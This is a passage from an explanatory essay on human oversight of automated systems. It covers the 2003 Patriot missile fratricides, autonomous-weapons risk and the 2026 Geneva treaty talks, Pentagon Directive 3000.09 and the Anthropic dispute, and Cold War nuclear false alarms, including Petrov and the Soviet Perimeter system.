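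Telling reviewers afterwards whether they were right may help too. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* re-examined all 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis and found that most of the experiments gave people little opportunity to learn. Results were somewhat better in experiments that told participants the outcomes. When the AI explained its answers, people and AI together did better than either alone if the people received this feedback, and fell short if they did not. Explanations may be of little use to people who never find out which ones were wrong. The paper describes its evidence as tentative and recommends experiments that vary the feedback directly.

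An organisation can also measure *c* and *f* for its own reviewers by slipping in cases whose right answer it already knows. Airports do this with baggage screeners, projecting images of fake weapons onto the X-ray display. The screeners see threats more often than they otherwise would, which helps keep them alert, and their employer learns how many they miss. Neither Article 14 nor Article 22 expressly requires such a test. An insurer whose doctors spend 1.2 seconds on a claim could use one to learn how often they catch a wrong decision.

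## Weapons that choose targets: the Patriot shootdowns and the treaty talks

During the invasion of Iraq in the spring of 2003, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three airmen. Both times, a computer had reported an enemy missile that did not exist. People were supervising the batteries, but the crew that fired at the British aircraft had only about a minute to decide.

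These cases often come up in debates about autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person approving each strike. In November 2026, governments agreed in Geneva to spend two more years drafting international rules for such weapons, but did not agree on whether the rules will be binding.

### How a Patriot battery decides

A Patriot battery has a radar, a control station and several missile launchers. A computer classifies each object the radar tracks by its flight path and other traits. In semi-automatic mode, the battery fires only if an operator authorises it, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it.

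In *Patriot Wars*, the psychologist John Hawley (2017), drawing on more than 35 years of work with Patriot, traces its automatic mode to Safeguard, a 1970s American system meant to intercept nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, where the sky is crowded and the computer is more likely to misidentify objects. When the army introduced Patriot in 1984, its guidance to crews was not to use the automatic mode.

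That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, because Iraq's ballistic missiles arrived too fast for people to handle each step of an interception. The army was delighted with the automatic mode and kept relying on it after the war. Hawley wrote a paper in 1992 warning of the consequences, but he could not persuade the people who developed the system and its training.

### The Tornado

At 2:48 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot crew was watching for ballistic missiles, and their battery's computer classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation (radar-homing) missile flying straight at the battery. The Patriot crew fired, killing both men on board the Tornado. MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005) names them as Kevin Main and David Williams.

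The British inquiry, summarised in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), found that the Patriot computer's criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles were too broad. Programmers had tried to cover the many types available worldwide, and the Tornado met the criteria as it came in to land. The inquiry thought the criteria should have covered only the known threat from Iraq.

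A system called identification friend or foe (IFF) should have prevented the mistake. The battery sends a radio signal, and a friendly aircraft automatically replies with a code. The Tornado's encrypted reply did not work, most likely because of a power supply failure, and the cockpit may not have shown a warning. Coalition aircraft also used a simpler, unencrypted code, but the battery had not loaded it. The computer treated the lack of a reply as a sign that the object was hostile, much as Michigan's benefit system treated an unanswered questionnaire as a sign of fraud.

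The battery's communications equipment was also still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only through a neighbouring battery's radio. The inquiry calls this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the crew was working alone, not that the machine fired by itself. With a better picture of the surrounding air traffic, the crew would have been more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft whose IFF had failed.

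The army had trained the crew to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The training covered generic threats but included little on how to spot false alarms. If the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado when its path changed as it came in to land.

US Central Command concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and followed existing procedures, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The procedures were therefore a large part of the problem, because they allowed a crew to fire at anything that met the criteria, and the criteria did not exclude a friendly aircraft with a broken transmitter.

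### The F/A-18

After the Tornado's loss, commanders wanted targets checked again before any launch. They had the batteries put their launchers on standby, which kept them from firing, but left the computers in automatic mode.

On 2 April, radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track. The officer directing the batteries at battalion level ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." Hawley says the officer only wanted to prepare. But the computer was in automatic mode, so the first launcher to become ready fired at the supposed missile. The officer either did not know which mode the batteries were in or forgot in the rush.

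The interceptor flew towards a target that did not exist, and its seeker probably locked on to a nearby US Navy F/A-18. The interceptor killed the pilot, Nathan White. UPI (2003) reported that in his last e-mail home, White had named avoiding American Patriots as one of his top concerns.

The new precaution had made the system harder to understand, because an order that sounded like preparation now had the same effect as an order to fire. Hawley regards both shootdowns as normal accidents in Perrow's sense. The label fits the F/A-18 shootdown better, because interference, an automatic mode and a routine order combined in a way nobody intended. The Tornado's loss owed more to criteria and training that an outsider could have criticised in advance.

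*Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (Ricks, 2004) reports that Central Command took more than 20 months to release its inquiry into White's death. An army board recommended a formal reprimand for the officer who gave the order, because he could have aborted the interceptor in flight. Hawley thought this was unfair, since the evidence against the track looked much clearer afterwards. White's father, a former combat pilot, told the newspaper that he did not hold the young men responsible.

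### Why the crews trusted the computer

Hawley puts most of the blame on the army. After 1991, it gave operators less training and staffed the batteries with less experienced crews. Their training was largely set drills, which taught them to carry out the steps of an engagement quickly but not to question whether there was a real target. Commanders also overestimated the system's reliability, and the crews came to share their view.

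The monotony of the work made this worse. In 2004, Major General Michael Vane asked the army's researchers how to keep crews alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley answered that people are very poor at this kind of supervision, and he concluded that a badly trained crew turns an automated weapon into a fully automatic one, regardless of the rules. The experiments on automation bias also suggest that people supervise automated systems poorly.

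It is also hard to blame a crew for firing when its screen shows a missile seconds from impact. Holding fire would save an aircraft if the alarm were false, but the crew and everyone nearby could die if the missile were real. An operator needs a good reason to think the computer is wrong before overruling it, and these operators had little information from any other source.

### Nine missiles and 41,000 flights

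Friendly flights far outnumbered enemy missiles. This was the best reason to doubt that a target was a missile, but the screen did not show it. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, counted about 41,000 flights by coalition aircraft in 30 days of war, while Patriot batteries engaged nine enemy ballistic missiles. The Board rounds this to 4,000 friendly flights for every hostile missile.

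When the thing an alarm looks for is that rare, even a very accurate alarm will often be false. This is the base-rate problem. Suppose the computers recognise every real missile and also mistake a small share of friendly flights for missiles:

| Friendly flights mistaken for a missile | False alarms | Real missiles | Share of alarms that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 41 | 9 | 82% |
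| 1 in 4,556 | 9 | 9 | 50% |
| 1 in 20,500 | 2 | 9 | 18% |
| 1 in 451,000 | 0.09 | 9 | 1% |

The third row matches what happened. Patriots handled 99.995 per cent of friendly flights safely, but two of their 11 engagements, almost one in five, brought down friendly aircraft, killing their crews. This row combines two different faults, because the F/A-18 was not mistaken for a missile. The first row shows what a system with 99.9 per cent accuracy would have done if crews had always trusted it.

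Sixty batteries were in the field, and several could detect the same aircraft, so the Board put the number of possible encounters in the millions. Because each was another chance to make the mistake, the true error rate per encounter must have been tiny.

The evidence that the Tornado was a missile was even weaker than the table suggests. All nine missiles in the Board's count were ballistic, and its summary records no Iraqi attack with an anti-radiation missile. If there were no such attacks, every anti-radiation missile alarm was false, however good the software. The missing IFF reply was also weak evidence. The Board writes that the encrypted IFF had "performed very poorly", and that this was no surprise after many training exercises. If one friendly flight in 100 failed to reply, there would have been 410 such flights, compared with nine missiles.

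The same settings could be right in another war. The Board notes that Patriot's largely automatic procedures suited heavy missile attacks. If an enemy fired 200 missiles while 200 friendly aircraft were flying, a computer that mistook one flight in 1,000 for a missile would probably make no mistakes. Twenty missiles arriving within a minute would leave an operator three seconds for each. In Iraq, one arrived about every three days, so there was far less reason to give up human judgement.

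### What changed afterwards

After the F/A-18's loss, the US Air Force required Patriot batteries to get its permission for every launch, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for a battery to ask, so in Hawley's view this took Patriot out of the war. Patriot fired no more missiles, and luckily Iraq did not either. The rule kept batteries from firing on false alarms, but it also gave up much of the defence against real missiles.

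The Board recommended repairing IFF, sharing more information between air defence systems, and giving operators more control. It also proposed safe corridors for returning aircraft. Like a price halt in a share market, a ban on firing into these corridors would protect against the computer's mistakes, so a misidentified aircraft inside one would still be safe. However, an enemy that learned the route could use it too.

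The army now checks engagement decisions more carefully and trains crews on incidents like those of 2003. Trainees learn to query the computer about its classifications. But Hawley wrote in 2017 that the training was not much longer than before, and that crews still moved on before they became proficient. Similar mistakes still occurred in tests, especially when events departed from the script.

### More damage before anyone can intervene

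Each of the two Patriot failures brought down only one aircraft. In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016), Paul Scharre, who helped write American policy on autonomous weapons at the Pentagon, asks what would happen if no person had to approve the next shot or could interrupt it. He compares autonomous weapons with otherwise similar ones that need human approval.

He calls the harm a weapon can do before someone corrects it its "damage potential". This grows with the power of the weapon, how fast it attacks, how much ammunition it carries, how far it can travel, and how long people take to intervene. His example is a set of four weapons that attack enemy radars. Two of them exist, and two are hypothetical. All four could use the same sensor and the same software to recognise a radar, so they could all make the same mistake:

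| Weapon | Who chooses the particular radar | How long it can fly | Wrong strikes before correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| HARM, a missile | A person, before launch | About 4.5 minutes | One |
| Harpy, a flying bomb that searches for radars | The weapon | More than 2.5 hours | One for each Harpy in the air |
| Drone that asks permission | A person, each time | Several hours | One |
| Drone that does not ask | The drone | 8 to 24 hours | As many as it has missiles |

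As Scharre acknowledges, a person who approves each strike may still approve a wrong one. But that person can hold back the next missile after seeing the result of the first.

He worries most about a whole fleet failing together. Every weapon of one type runs the same software, so a fault in one is likely to be in all of them, as it was in Waymo's cars. Soldiers make mistakes too, but thousands of them rarely make the same one at the same moment.

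Suppose 100 drones carry four missiles each. If people approve each of the 400 strikes and wrongly approve one in 100, independently, a campaign will average four wrong strikes. Fewer than one campaign in 1,000 will have more than a dozen. Now suppose the drones act alone and strike perfectly, except that in one campaign in 200, a shared fault sends all 400 missiles to the wrong targets. The drones then average only two wrong strikes per campaign, so they look twice as safe, even though a single campaign can have 400. A military that tests its drones in 50 exercises would probably never see the fault.

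The Patriot crews' training weakens one part of Scharre's argument, which relies on people being different from one another. The army had drilled its operators to respond alike and to trust the same screen, so a different crew might well have fired at the Tornado too. Human approval protects against a shared fault only if people have information and habits of their own.

Scharre thinks militaries might lawfully use autonomous weapons today in places without civilians, such as under the sea, with tight limits on time and area. The weapons could also be useful where an enemy jams communications. Whenever possible, he prefers to combine a machine's speed and precision with a person who handles the unexpected.

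### When opposing systems meet

A weapon can fail by accident, as a power station can, but it also faces an enemy who is trying to make it fail. Scharre lists hacking, false signals and a subtler method he calls behavioural hacking, in which the enemy learns how a weapon responds and exploits those responses. If a drone always turns to follow a certain radar signal, the enemy can steer it with a cheap transmitter.

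Opposing weapons can also set each other off by accident. Suppose two hostile countries send drones to patrol the same strait during a crisis. One country's drones track any aircraft that comes within ten kilometres. The other's treat being tracked as the start of an attack and fire first. Each rule might seem reasonable to the officers who wrote it, and neither side can test its drones against the other's. If two opposing drones meet, one could fire within seconds, although neither government has decided to fight. Scharre warns that sending an armed, fully autonomous drone on patrol may hand the drone the decision to start hostilities.

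He compares this with the trading programs in the 2010 Flash Crash, which a five-second pause in trading was enough to stop. The comparison is useful, but war is harder because two air forces that distrust each other have no equivalent of the exchange, which can halt every trader at once.

People can make this kind of mistake without autonomous weapons, but autonomous weapons would leave less time to discover it. In a third Patriot incident in 2003, an American pilot fired on a friendly Patriot battery after mistaking it for an enemy missile system, according to the Defense Science Board.

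### What control would have to mean

Article 36, a British campaign group, brought the demand for "meaningful human control" into the debate in 2013. Governments disagree about how much a commander must know about a weapon and whether someone must approve each target.

Scharre sets legal and moral questions aside and argues that control is effective when the operator can predict how the system will behave, including when it will fail, and can correct it in time. The Patriot crews had the formal power to stop both launches, but neither had effective control in this sense. The crew that fired at the Tornado had little training in spotting the computer's false alarms, and the officer in the second case did not realise what his order would do.

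American missile defences have long had to operate under "positive human control", but according to Hawley no one has clearly defined it. That makes the requirement easy to meet on paper. He says developers and commanders claim to satisfy it even if that means little more than "a warm body at the system's control station".

### The case for a ban

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, wants a treaty that bans autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot adequately predict and autonomous weapons that target people. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots and the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, seek much the same. *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026) reports that Türk would ban weapons that target people "whether by design or in practice".

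The first ban follows from the law, which requires an attacker to distinguish civilians from fighters, avoid civilian harm out of proportion to the military gain, and take precautions. A commander who cannot predict what a weapon will strike, or when, cannot make those judgements. Supporters of the second ban often argue on moral grounds that a machine should not decide to kill a human being. They also make the practical argument that a person's status is hard to recognise. A tank is almost always a military object, but a man with a rifle may be a soldier, a farmer or someone trying to surrender. Georgia Haines, an ICRC legal adviser, called the risk of misidentification "incredibly high", according to IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules*.

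Neither ban would clearly have covered Patriot, because it was aimed at missiles and its makers would have called it predictable. The ICRC's other recommendations, in place since 2021, are more relevant. They would restrict all remaining autonomous weapons by type of target, duration, area and scale, and require that a person can intervene in time. The limit on targets would have done little, because the computer had misidentified the aircraft as missiles. A limit on area, such as a corridor for returning aircraft, could have saved the Tornado.

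### The case against a binding treaty

The United States, Russia and Israel oppose a mandate to negotiate binding rules. They argue that the law of war already applies to every weapon, including autonomous ones. The United States largely favours letting each state set its own controls in line with that law, according to a Guardian report relayed by Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026).

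This is correct about the law, and no new treaty is needed to make attacking civilians illegal. But the existing rules do not set how long a weapon may search without supervision or how well its users must understand it. Each state decides both for itself, usually in secret.

Opponents of strict limits also argue that some attacks are too fast for people to handle. Hawley, who criticises Patriot, accepts that a high level of automation is clearly necessary against a mass of incoming missiles. He adds that operators who trust the machine too little can also cause disaster. These points support an exception for defence against missiles and shells, but not for weapons that target people. The ICRC's proposals would restrict such defensive systems, not ban them.

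The strongest argument for autonomous weapons is that they could spare civilians. In a paper for the Geneva talks in 2018, the American delegation argued that automated targeting can be more accurate, and that weapons can be built to disable themselves if they miss their target. It added that a machine with no crew has less need to shoot immediately in self-defence. That point applies to the Tornado shootdown, in which the Patriot crew fired to protect itself. Russia has also said at the talks that automation can reduce unintended strikes on civilians, and Israel has asked other states to keep an open mind about the possible benefits.

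*Meaning-less Human Control* examines the Patriot shootdowns alongside three cases in which air defence crews destroyed airliners. In the first, in 1988, the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. The ship's computer had correctly recorded the airliner climbing, but members of the crew reported it descending towards them, so a machine acting on its own data might not have fired.

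Waymo's record shows that software can be safer than people at a dangerous task, but armies have no comparable record for autonomous weapons. An enemy will also change its behaviour to defeat whatever software it faces. Gains in precision are therefore possible but unproven, and governments that rely on them should be willing to publish test results.

### The Geneva talks of November 2026

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 member states. Its protocols restrict weapons such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Members decide by consensus, so a single state can block a new rule.

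Before the conference, an expert group had agreed on elements of a possible instrument on autonomous weapons but not on its legal status. Fifty states wanted the conference to order formal negotiations. An Irish-led group proposed 25 days of talks in 2027 and a draft protocol by the end of that year. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama submitted a proposal for binding rules, according to a Reuters report relayed by the Afghan news agency Khaama Press. The United States preferred non-binding guidelines and proposed taking five years to draft them.

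Russia held up the opening session on 16 November by demanding that observers speak only at the end. No other state supported it, IBTimes UK reports. Negotiations ran through the last night and ended shortly before 5 a.m. on 21 November. Diplomats accused Russia of deliberate obstruction but said the Americans had looked for a compromise, according to a Guardian report relayed by Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*.

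The expert group now has a mandate to work out an instrument by consensus in 2027 and 2028. In 2028 it is to recommend the instrument's legal form, which could be a binding protocol or something weaker. The UN disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the mandate a "significant achievement" and said a binding instrument was still possible. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity, according to Anews, a Turkish news outlet.

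Most governments want more than this. In October 2026, 163 states in the UN General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, backed a non-binding resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument. Somewhat fewer support a binding treaty. Stop Killer Robots counts 130 countries in favour and says more than 95 spoke up for one at the conference. Reports conflict on where some states stand. IBTimes UK lists France and Germany among the states that wanted a strict timetable for binding rules, while Antena 3 lists them among the opponents.

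The campaigners want to take the negotiations to the General Assembly instead, where no single state has a veto. States have gone outside the convention before, to negotiate the ban on cluster munitions adopted in 2008. Russia, Ukraine and the United States never joined that ban, and Russia and Ukraine have used cluster munitions in their war. A treaty on autonomous weapons without the main military powers might have the same weakness, but waiting for their consent lets them decide what the treaty contains and when it is adopted.

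### Directive 3000.09 and the dispute with Anthropic

In the meantime, the main American limit is the Pentagon's own policy, Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It requires weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which need not mean approving each target. The directive does not ban autonomous weapons or use the phrase "meaningful human control".

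The directive is more specific about failure. A weapon must complete its attacks within the time and area its commander intended, or else stop or ask for further instructions. This form of automatic stop addresses Scharre's worry about a drone that keeps firing until it runs out of missiles. Senior officials must review most autonomous weapons before development and again before use. The directive exempts some supervised systems that defend bases and ships against sudden or massed attacks, so the systems most like the Patriot of 2003 can avoid this review. The deputy secretary can also waive it when there is an urgent military need.

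In early 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, fell out over who should set limits on the military use of AI. Anthropic, which had a defence contract worth up to $200 million, refused to let the military use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon wanted its suppliers to permit any lawful use. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that fully autonomous weapons might one day prove vital to national defence, but that current models were not reliable enough to run them. The Pentagon replied that it had no interest in using Claude that way, and that a company should not dictate how the armed forces operate.

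On 27 February, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, said he would designate the company a supply chain risk, a label meant to keep its products out of military contracts. Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures. But in April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a separate designation.

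Claude is a general-purpose model, but Amodei's objection would apply equally to a narrow targeting program whose error rate is too high. A supplier may know more about that rate than its customer does, but its contract restricts the use of only its own products. OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon on the night of Trump's order. Directive 3000.09 covers weapons from every supplier, but the Pentagon can rewrite it without asking Congress.

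## Nuclear warning and launch: the false alarms of 1979 to 1983

Between November 1979 and September 1983, computers in the United States and the Soviet Union repeatedly showed nuclear attacks that were not happening. Nobody launched a missile in response, largely because neither country had given its warning computers the authority to fire. In the United States, duty officers could respond to an alarm by starting the engines of nuclear bombers within two minutes, but only the president could order a launch.

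There are good reasons to withhold that authority. A wrong launch could kill many millions of people, and nobody can recall a ballistic missile in flight. The loss from Knight's router depended on how long staff took to stop it, but people have to catch a nuclear error before launch, and they have little time to do so.

### How the American system worked

*Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), written by two senators after they investigated the system's failures, describes how it worked. Satellites detected the heat of missile engines, and ground radars then tracked the missiles. Because the two methods relied on different physical effects, each was a check on the other. A missile from the Soviet Union would take about 30 minutes to arrive, and one from a submarine could take much less.

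Most of the data went to the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), an American and Canadian headquarters inside a mountain in Colorado. NORAD analysed it and passed the results to three other command posts: the Pentagon, its backup in Maryland, and Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the bombers. The satellites and the main radars watching for submarine-launched missiles also sent their data directly to all four posts, so duty officers could compare NORAD's results with the original data.

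If something looked wrong, the posts held a telephone conference. The second level, a threat assessment conference, brought in senior commanders. The third, which nobody had ever called, would have brought in the president.

### November 1979: test data on the live screens

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, SAC and the Pentagon showed a mass attack that included more than 200 missiles from submarines. The defence secretary, Harold Brown, explained to President Carter in a secret memorandum that a simulated attack, meant for testing, had got into the live warning system. The White House aide William Odom forwarded the memorandum in *NORAD False Alarm* (1979).

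The simulation was realistic, and NORAD's staff did not recognise it at first. They checked the warning against the satellites and radars, which were working normally and had detected no missiles. Officers at SAC and the Pentagon noticed discrepancies within a minute. According to Brown, the threat assessment conference judged the attack false less than six minutes after the first alarm. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives the time as eight minutes.

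By then, ten fighters had taken off, as had the aircraft from which the president would command a nuclear war, without him on board. Brown wrote that no American nuclear forces had gone on higher alert, but Kimball (2019), writing for the Arms Control Association, says that bombers and missiles went on full alert. Brown's account is probably more accurate, since he was reporting to the president in secret and admitted other mistakes.

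The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified documents, shows that test data moved to the live display while staff were testing software on NORAD's own computers. Engineers could never reproduce how this happened, so the cause was less clear than newspapers suggested when they blamed an employee for loading the wrong tape. NORAD had earlier asked for a separate test computer, but its superiors refused for lack of funds. After the alarm, the Air Force installed a separate test facility for $16 million, according to *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by the congressional auditor, GAO.

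The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, privately complained to Carter that the error was "fraught with a tremendous danger". Marshal Shulman, a State Department adviser, wrote that such alerts were not rare and that the complacency about them disturbed him.

### June 1980: a faulty chip

The next false attack made much less sense. It began at 2:25 a.m. in Washington on 3 June 1980. In *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023), the nuclear researcher Pavel Podvig pieced together a timeline from several official accounts that do not quite agree:

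| Minutes after the first alarm | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0 | SAC's screen shows two submarine missiles, then 200 after 18 seconds |
| 2 | SAC sends bomber and tanker crews to start their engines |
| 3 | NORAD reports that no sensor has detected a missile |
| 6 | SAC's screen shows 2,020 land-based missiles |
| 12 | The Pentagon's screen shows 200 submarine missiles |
| 14 | The Pentagon's duty officer opens a conference |
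| 24 | The same officer raises it to a threat assessment conference |
| 26 | An airborne command post takes off in the Pacific |
| 32 | The conference ends |
| 33 | SAC ends its alert |

At one point the Pentagon's screen showed that 220 missiles had already landed. The officers had good reason to doubt this, because the sensors showed nothing, the numbers made no military sense, and different command posts saw different attacks. Hart and Goldwater found that all the posts had dismissed the data within minutes.

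A 46-cent chip probably caused the trouble. NORAD tested its lines by continually sending messages in the same format as an attack warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. The chip randomly replaced some zeros with twos. The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), Brown's second memorandum to Carter, explains that NORAD's own screen received its information by another route and never showed the false missiles. NORAD's staff therefore could not see what their computer was sending to everyone else.

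Engineers installed a program to catch the error, then ran the computers in the same configuration to reproduce it. On 6 June the error came back, the new program missed it, and SAC sent its crews to their aircraft again. Afterwards NORAD changed the format of the test messages and added a screen showing what it sent out. SAC told its duty officers that, under most conditions, they should compare NORAD's warnings with the direct sensor data before alerting the crews.

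The chip does not fully explain the false alarms. On 28 May, the backup post's screen showed 9,000 missiles for a few seconds, and on 6 June the Pentagon's screen showed six. Podvig notes that inserting twos would not produce either number. Later tests also failed to make the chip malfunction again.

During one of these alarms, Odom telephoned Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, at about 3 a.m. to say that some 250 Soviet missiles were on their way. He called again to say the number was 2,200. Brzezinski believed that the president would have three to seven minutes to order retaliation. He was about to ring Carter when Odom called a third time to say that other warning systems showed no launches. Robert Gates, who later ran the CIA, dates the calls to November 1979. Kimball gives 3 June 1980, which is probably right because the hour fits the June alarm.

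### How close was it?

Hart and Goldwater concluded that the country had not been close to nuclear war in June 1980, because people had judged the data correctly and prevented any irreversible step. They considered it prudent to have started the bombers' engines. Their assessment is fair as far as the launch decision goes, because several more steps remained between starting the engines and an attack.

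Podvig is less impressed by how the officers responded. They knew early on that the data was false, yet the alert lasted 33 minutes, and they raised its level ten minutes after the first conference began. The senators say the duty officer did this to end the incident and reassure everyone, an explanation Podvig calls too generous. He thinks the officers were following a checklist with no instructions for a screen they did not trust. The aircraft in the Pacific took off because a threat assessment conference was under way, although NORAD had already said there was no attack.

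Scott Sagan, a political scientist who studied the alarms, thought they could have ended worse if the Soviet Union had been testing missiles at the time or a political crisis had made officers more nervous. Each side could also mistake the other's precautions for preparations to attack. When journalists asked whether such a mistake could start a chain reaction, a defence official said only that he hoped the Soviet safeguards were as good as the American ones.

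### September 1983: Stanislav Petrov

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched a missile from Montana. Four more reports followed. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in command of the bunker near Moscow that had to check such warnings. His screens listed the report's reliability as high.

Petrov judged the alarm false for two main reasons. He had learned to expect an American attack with hundreds of missiles, and he had no confirmation from radars or telescopes, according to Korducki (2025), in *The Man Who Helped Avert Nuclear Armageddon*. The lack of confirmation was weak evidence at first. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, estimate that satellites gave up to 30 minutes' warning and radars up to 15. A real missile would therefore have been in flight for about 15 minutes before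 the radars could see it.

Sunlight probably caused the false alarm. The satellite viewed the missile fields at a shallow angle, and near the autumn equinox high clouds could reflect sunlight into its sensors. Forden and colleagues describe this explanation as a guess, but it fits the satellite's position that night. The system had entered service only that year. Soon after the false alarm, the Soviet Union apparently added a satellite that watched the same fields from a very different angle.

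The common claim that Petrov prevented a nuclear war probably overstates his role. He had no authority to launch anything, and the alarm went automatically to command posts above him. Podvig told Korducki that "nobody would've launched anything based on that information". According to Podvig, the Soviet leadership could have issued a preliminary command that made a launch order possible, but would have waited for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil before ordering a launch.

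There is some doubt about this too. In 2000, Podvig and his co-authors wrote that it was unclear what launch arrangements were in force at the time. If Petrov had confirmed the attack, his superiors would have had a few minutes to decide whether an officer and a satellite system were both wrong, in a year when they feared an American first strike. They might well have decided correctly. But Petrov could not have known that they would, and it took courage to contradict a computer system his superiors were proud of.

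### What an alarm is worth

Like the Patriot crews of 2003, these officers faced the base-rate problem: most alarms for a very rare event are false. Suppose there is a one-in-a-million chance of an attack on any given day. A sensor detects 99 per cent of attacks and gives a false alarm once in 1,000 days. With *n* independent sensors all giving the alarm on the same day, the probability of an attack is

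*P* = *pd*ⁿ / (*pd*ⁿ + (1 − *p*)*f*ⁿ)

where *p* is the daily chance of an attack, *d* the detection rate and *f* the daily chance of a false alarm. For one sensor, this is 0.00000099 / (0.00000099 + 0.001), or about one in 1,000.

A second sensor just as good raises the probability only to about one in two. A third would raise it to 99.9 per cent. But these figures assume that the sensors are fully independent, so that whatever fools one has no effect on the others. If the second sensor is also fooled in even a small share of the first one's false alarms, much of the benefit disappears:

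| What gives the alarm | Chance that it means an attack | Average time between false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 1 in 1,000 | 2.7 years |
| Two, fooled together in 1 in 10 of the first's false alarms | 1 in 100 | 27 years |
| Two, fooled together in 1 in 100 | 1 in 11 | 270 years |
| Two, fully independent | 1 in 2 | 2,700 years |

The last column is also how often a machine would start a war by mistake if it fired whenever the alarm sounded.

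Warning systems are hard to make fully independent. In November 1979, several command posts saw the same false attack because all their screens drew on one computer. A single alignment of the sun probably caused all five of Petrov's missile reports. Sunlight would not mislead both satellites and radars, but NORAD combined their data in the same computers, and in 1981 GAO was still asking for a reliable power supply for those computers. Separate sensors can also detect the same real missile. In March 1980, the Soviet Union fired four missiles from a submarine in a training exercise, and one seemed to be heading for the United States. Satellites and radars could both have reported that launch correctly, but their agreement would not have shown that it was an attack.

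Actual alarms were also more frequent than in this example. Hart and Goldwater counted 147 conferences about possible threats to North America in the 18 months to June 1980, or about one every four days. Four of these reached the level of a threat assessment. If a single indication is wrong every four days, only about one in 250,000 such indications means an attack. GAO reported in 1985 that NORAD was still having false events, even after the repairs that followed 1980.

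The one-in-a-million figure is an assumption, and it would be far too low in a crisis. If the chance of attack rose to one in 1,000 a day, a single alarm would have about an even chance of being real. Officers would then have much more reason to believe the alarm and act on it, although a faulty chip or a cloud would be just as likely to cause a false one.

This calculation can include Petrov's reasoning about the five missiles. If only one in 100 real attacks would begin with so few missiles, while most false alarms show a similarly small number, the chance of a real attack falls from one in 1,000 to about one in 100,000. But a few missiles aimed at Moscow could have been an attempt to kill the Soviet leaders before they could respond, which those leaders feared.

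### Perimeter, the Soviet "dead hand"

In the 1980s the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter so that it could retaliate even if such an attack succeeded. The National Security Archive describes it as semi-automatic. Under certain conditions, such as nuclear explosions and a loss of contact with political and military leaders, a few officers in a deep bunker could launch special rockets. These would fly over the country and transmit launch orders to the missiles in their silos.

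The journalist David Hoffman reports in *The Dead Hand* (2009) that Soviet planners considered a fully automatic version of Perimeter but rejected it. The bunker crew remained, but it is unclear how much judgement they could use. They might have been there to decide whether to fire, or only to carry out a decision once the conditions were met. With their leaders dead and their communications cut, they would have had little besides the system's own sensors to go on. Bruce Blair, a former American launch officer who studied the system, was uneasy that it left launch orders to so few people and so much automation. Perimeter's later history remains secret, although a Russian general said in 2011 that it still existed.

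Perimeter may also have made a mistaken launch less likely. A leader who fears losing the chance to retaliate has a reason to fire on the first warning. Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who worked on the system, argued that Perimeter removed that reason, because the leader could switch it on and wait to see whether the attack was real. Requiring actual nuclear explosions is also a much stricter test than a satellite warning, because sunlight or a faulty chip can cause a false warning but not an explosion. But the Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret, so it could not deter an enemy who didn't know it existed.

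### The case for an American version

In 2019, the nuclear strategists Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin proposed something similar for the United States in *America Needs a "Dead Hand"*. They argued that faster and stealthier missiles were shrinking the time between detection and impact. A president might soon be unable to assess an attack, choose a response and send the order before the attack destroyed the system for sending it. An enemy that expected to prevent a response in this way might be tempted to strike first. They suggested an AI system that would detect an attack and direct the response according to decisions the president had made in advance.

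Lowther and McGiffin are right that deterrence depends on the enemy believing that retaliation will follow, but retaliation does not have to be fast. American submarines at sea would survive a surprise attack and could respond hours or days later, so the president does not need to order a launch before the incoming missiles land. Their better point is that somebody still has to be alive to send the order. Airborne command posts exist for this purpose. Britain also addresses the problem without a machine, by having each prime minister write a sealed letter telling submarine commanders what to do if the government has been destroyed.

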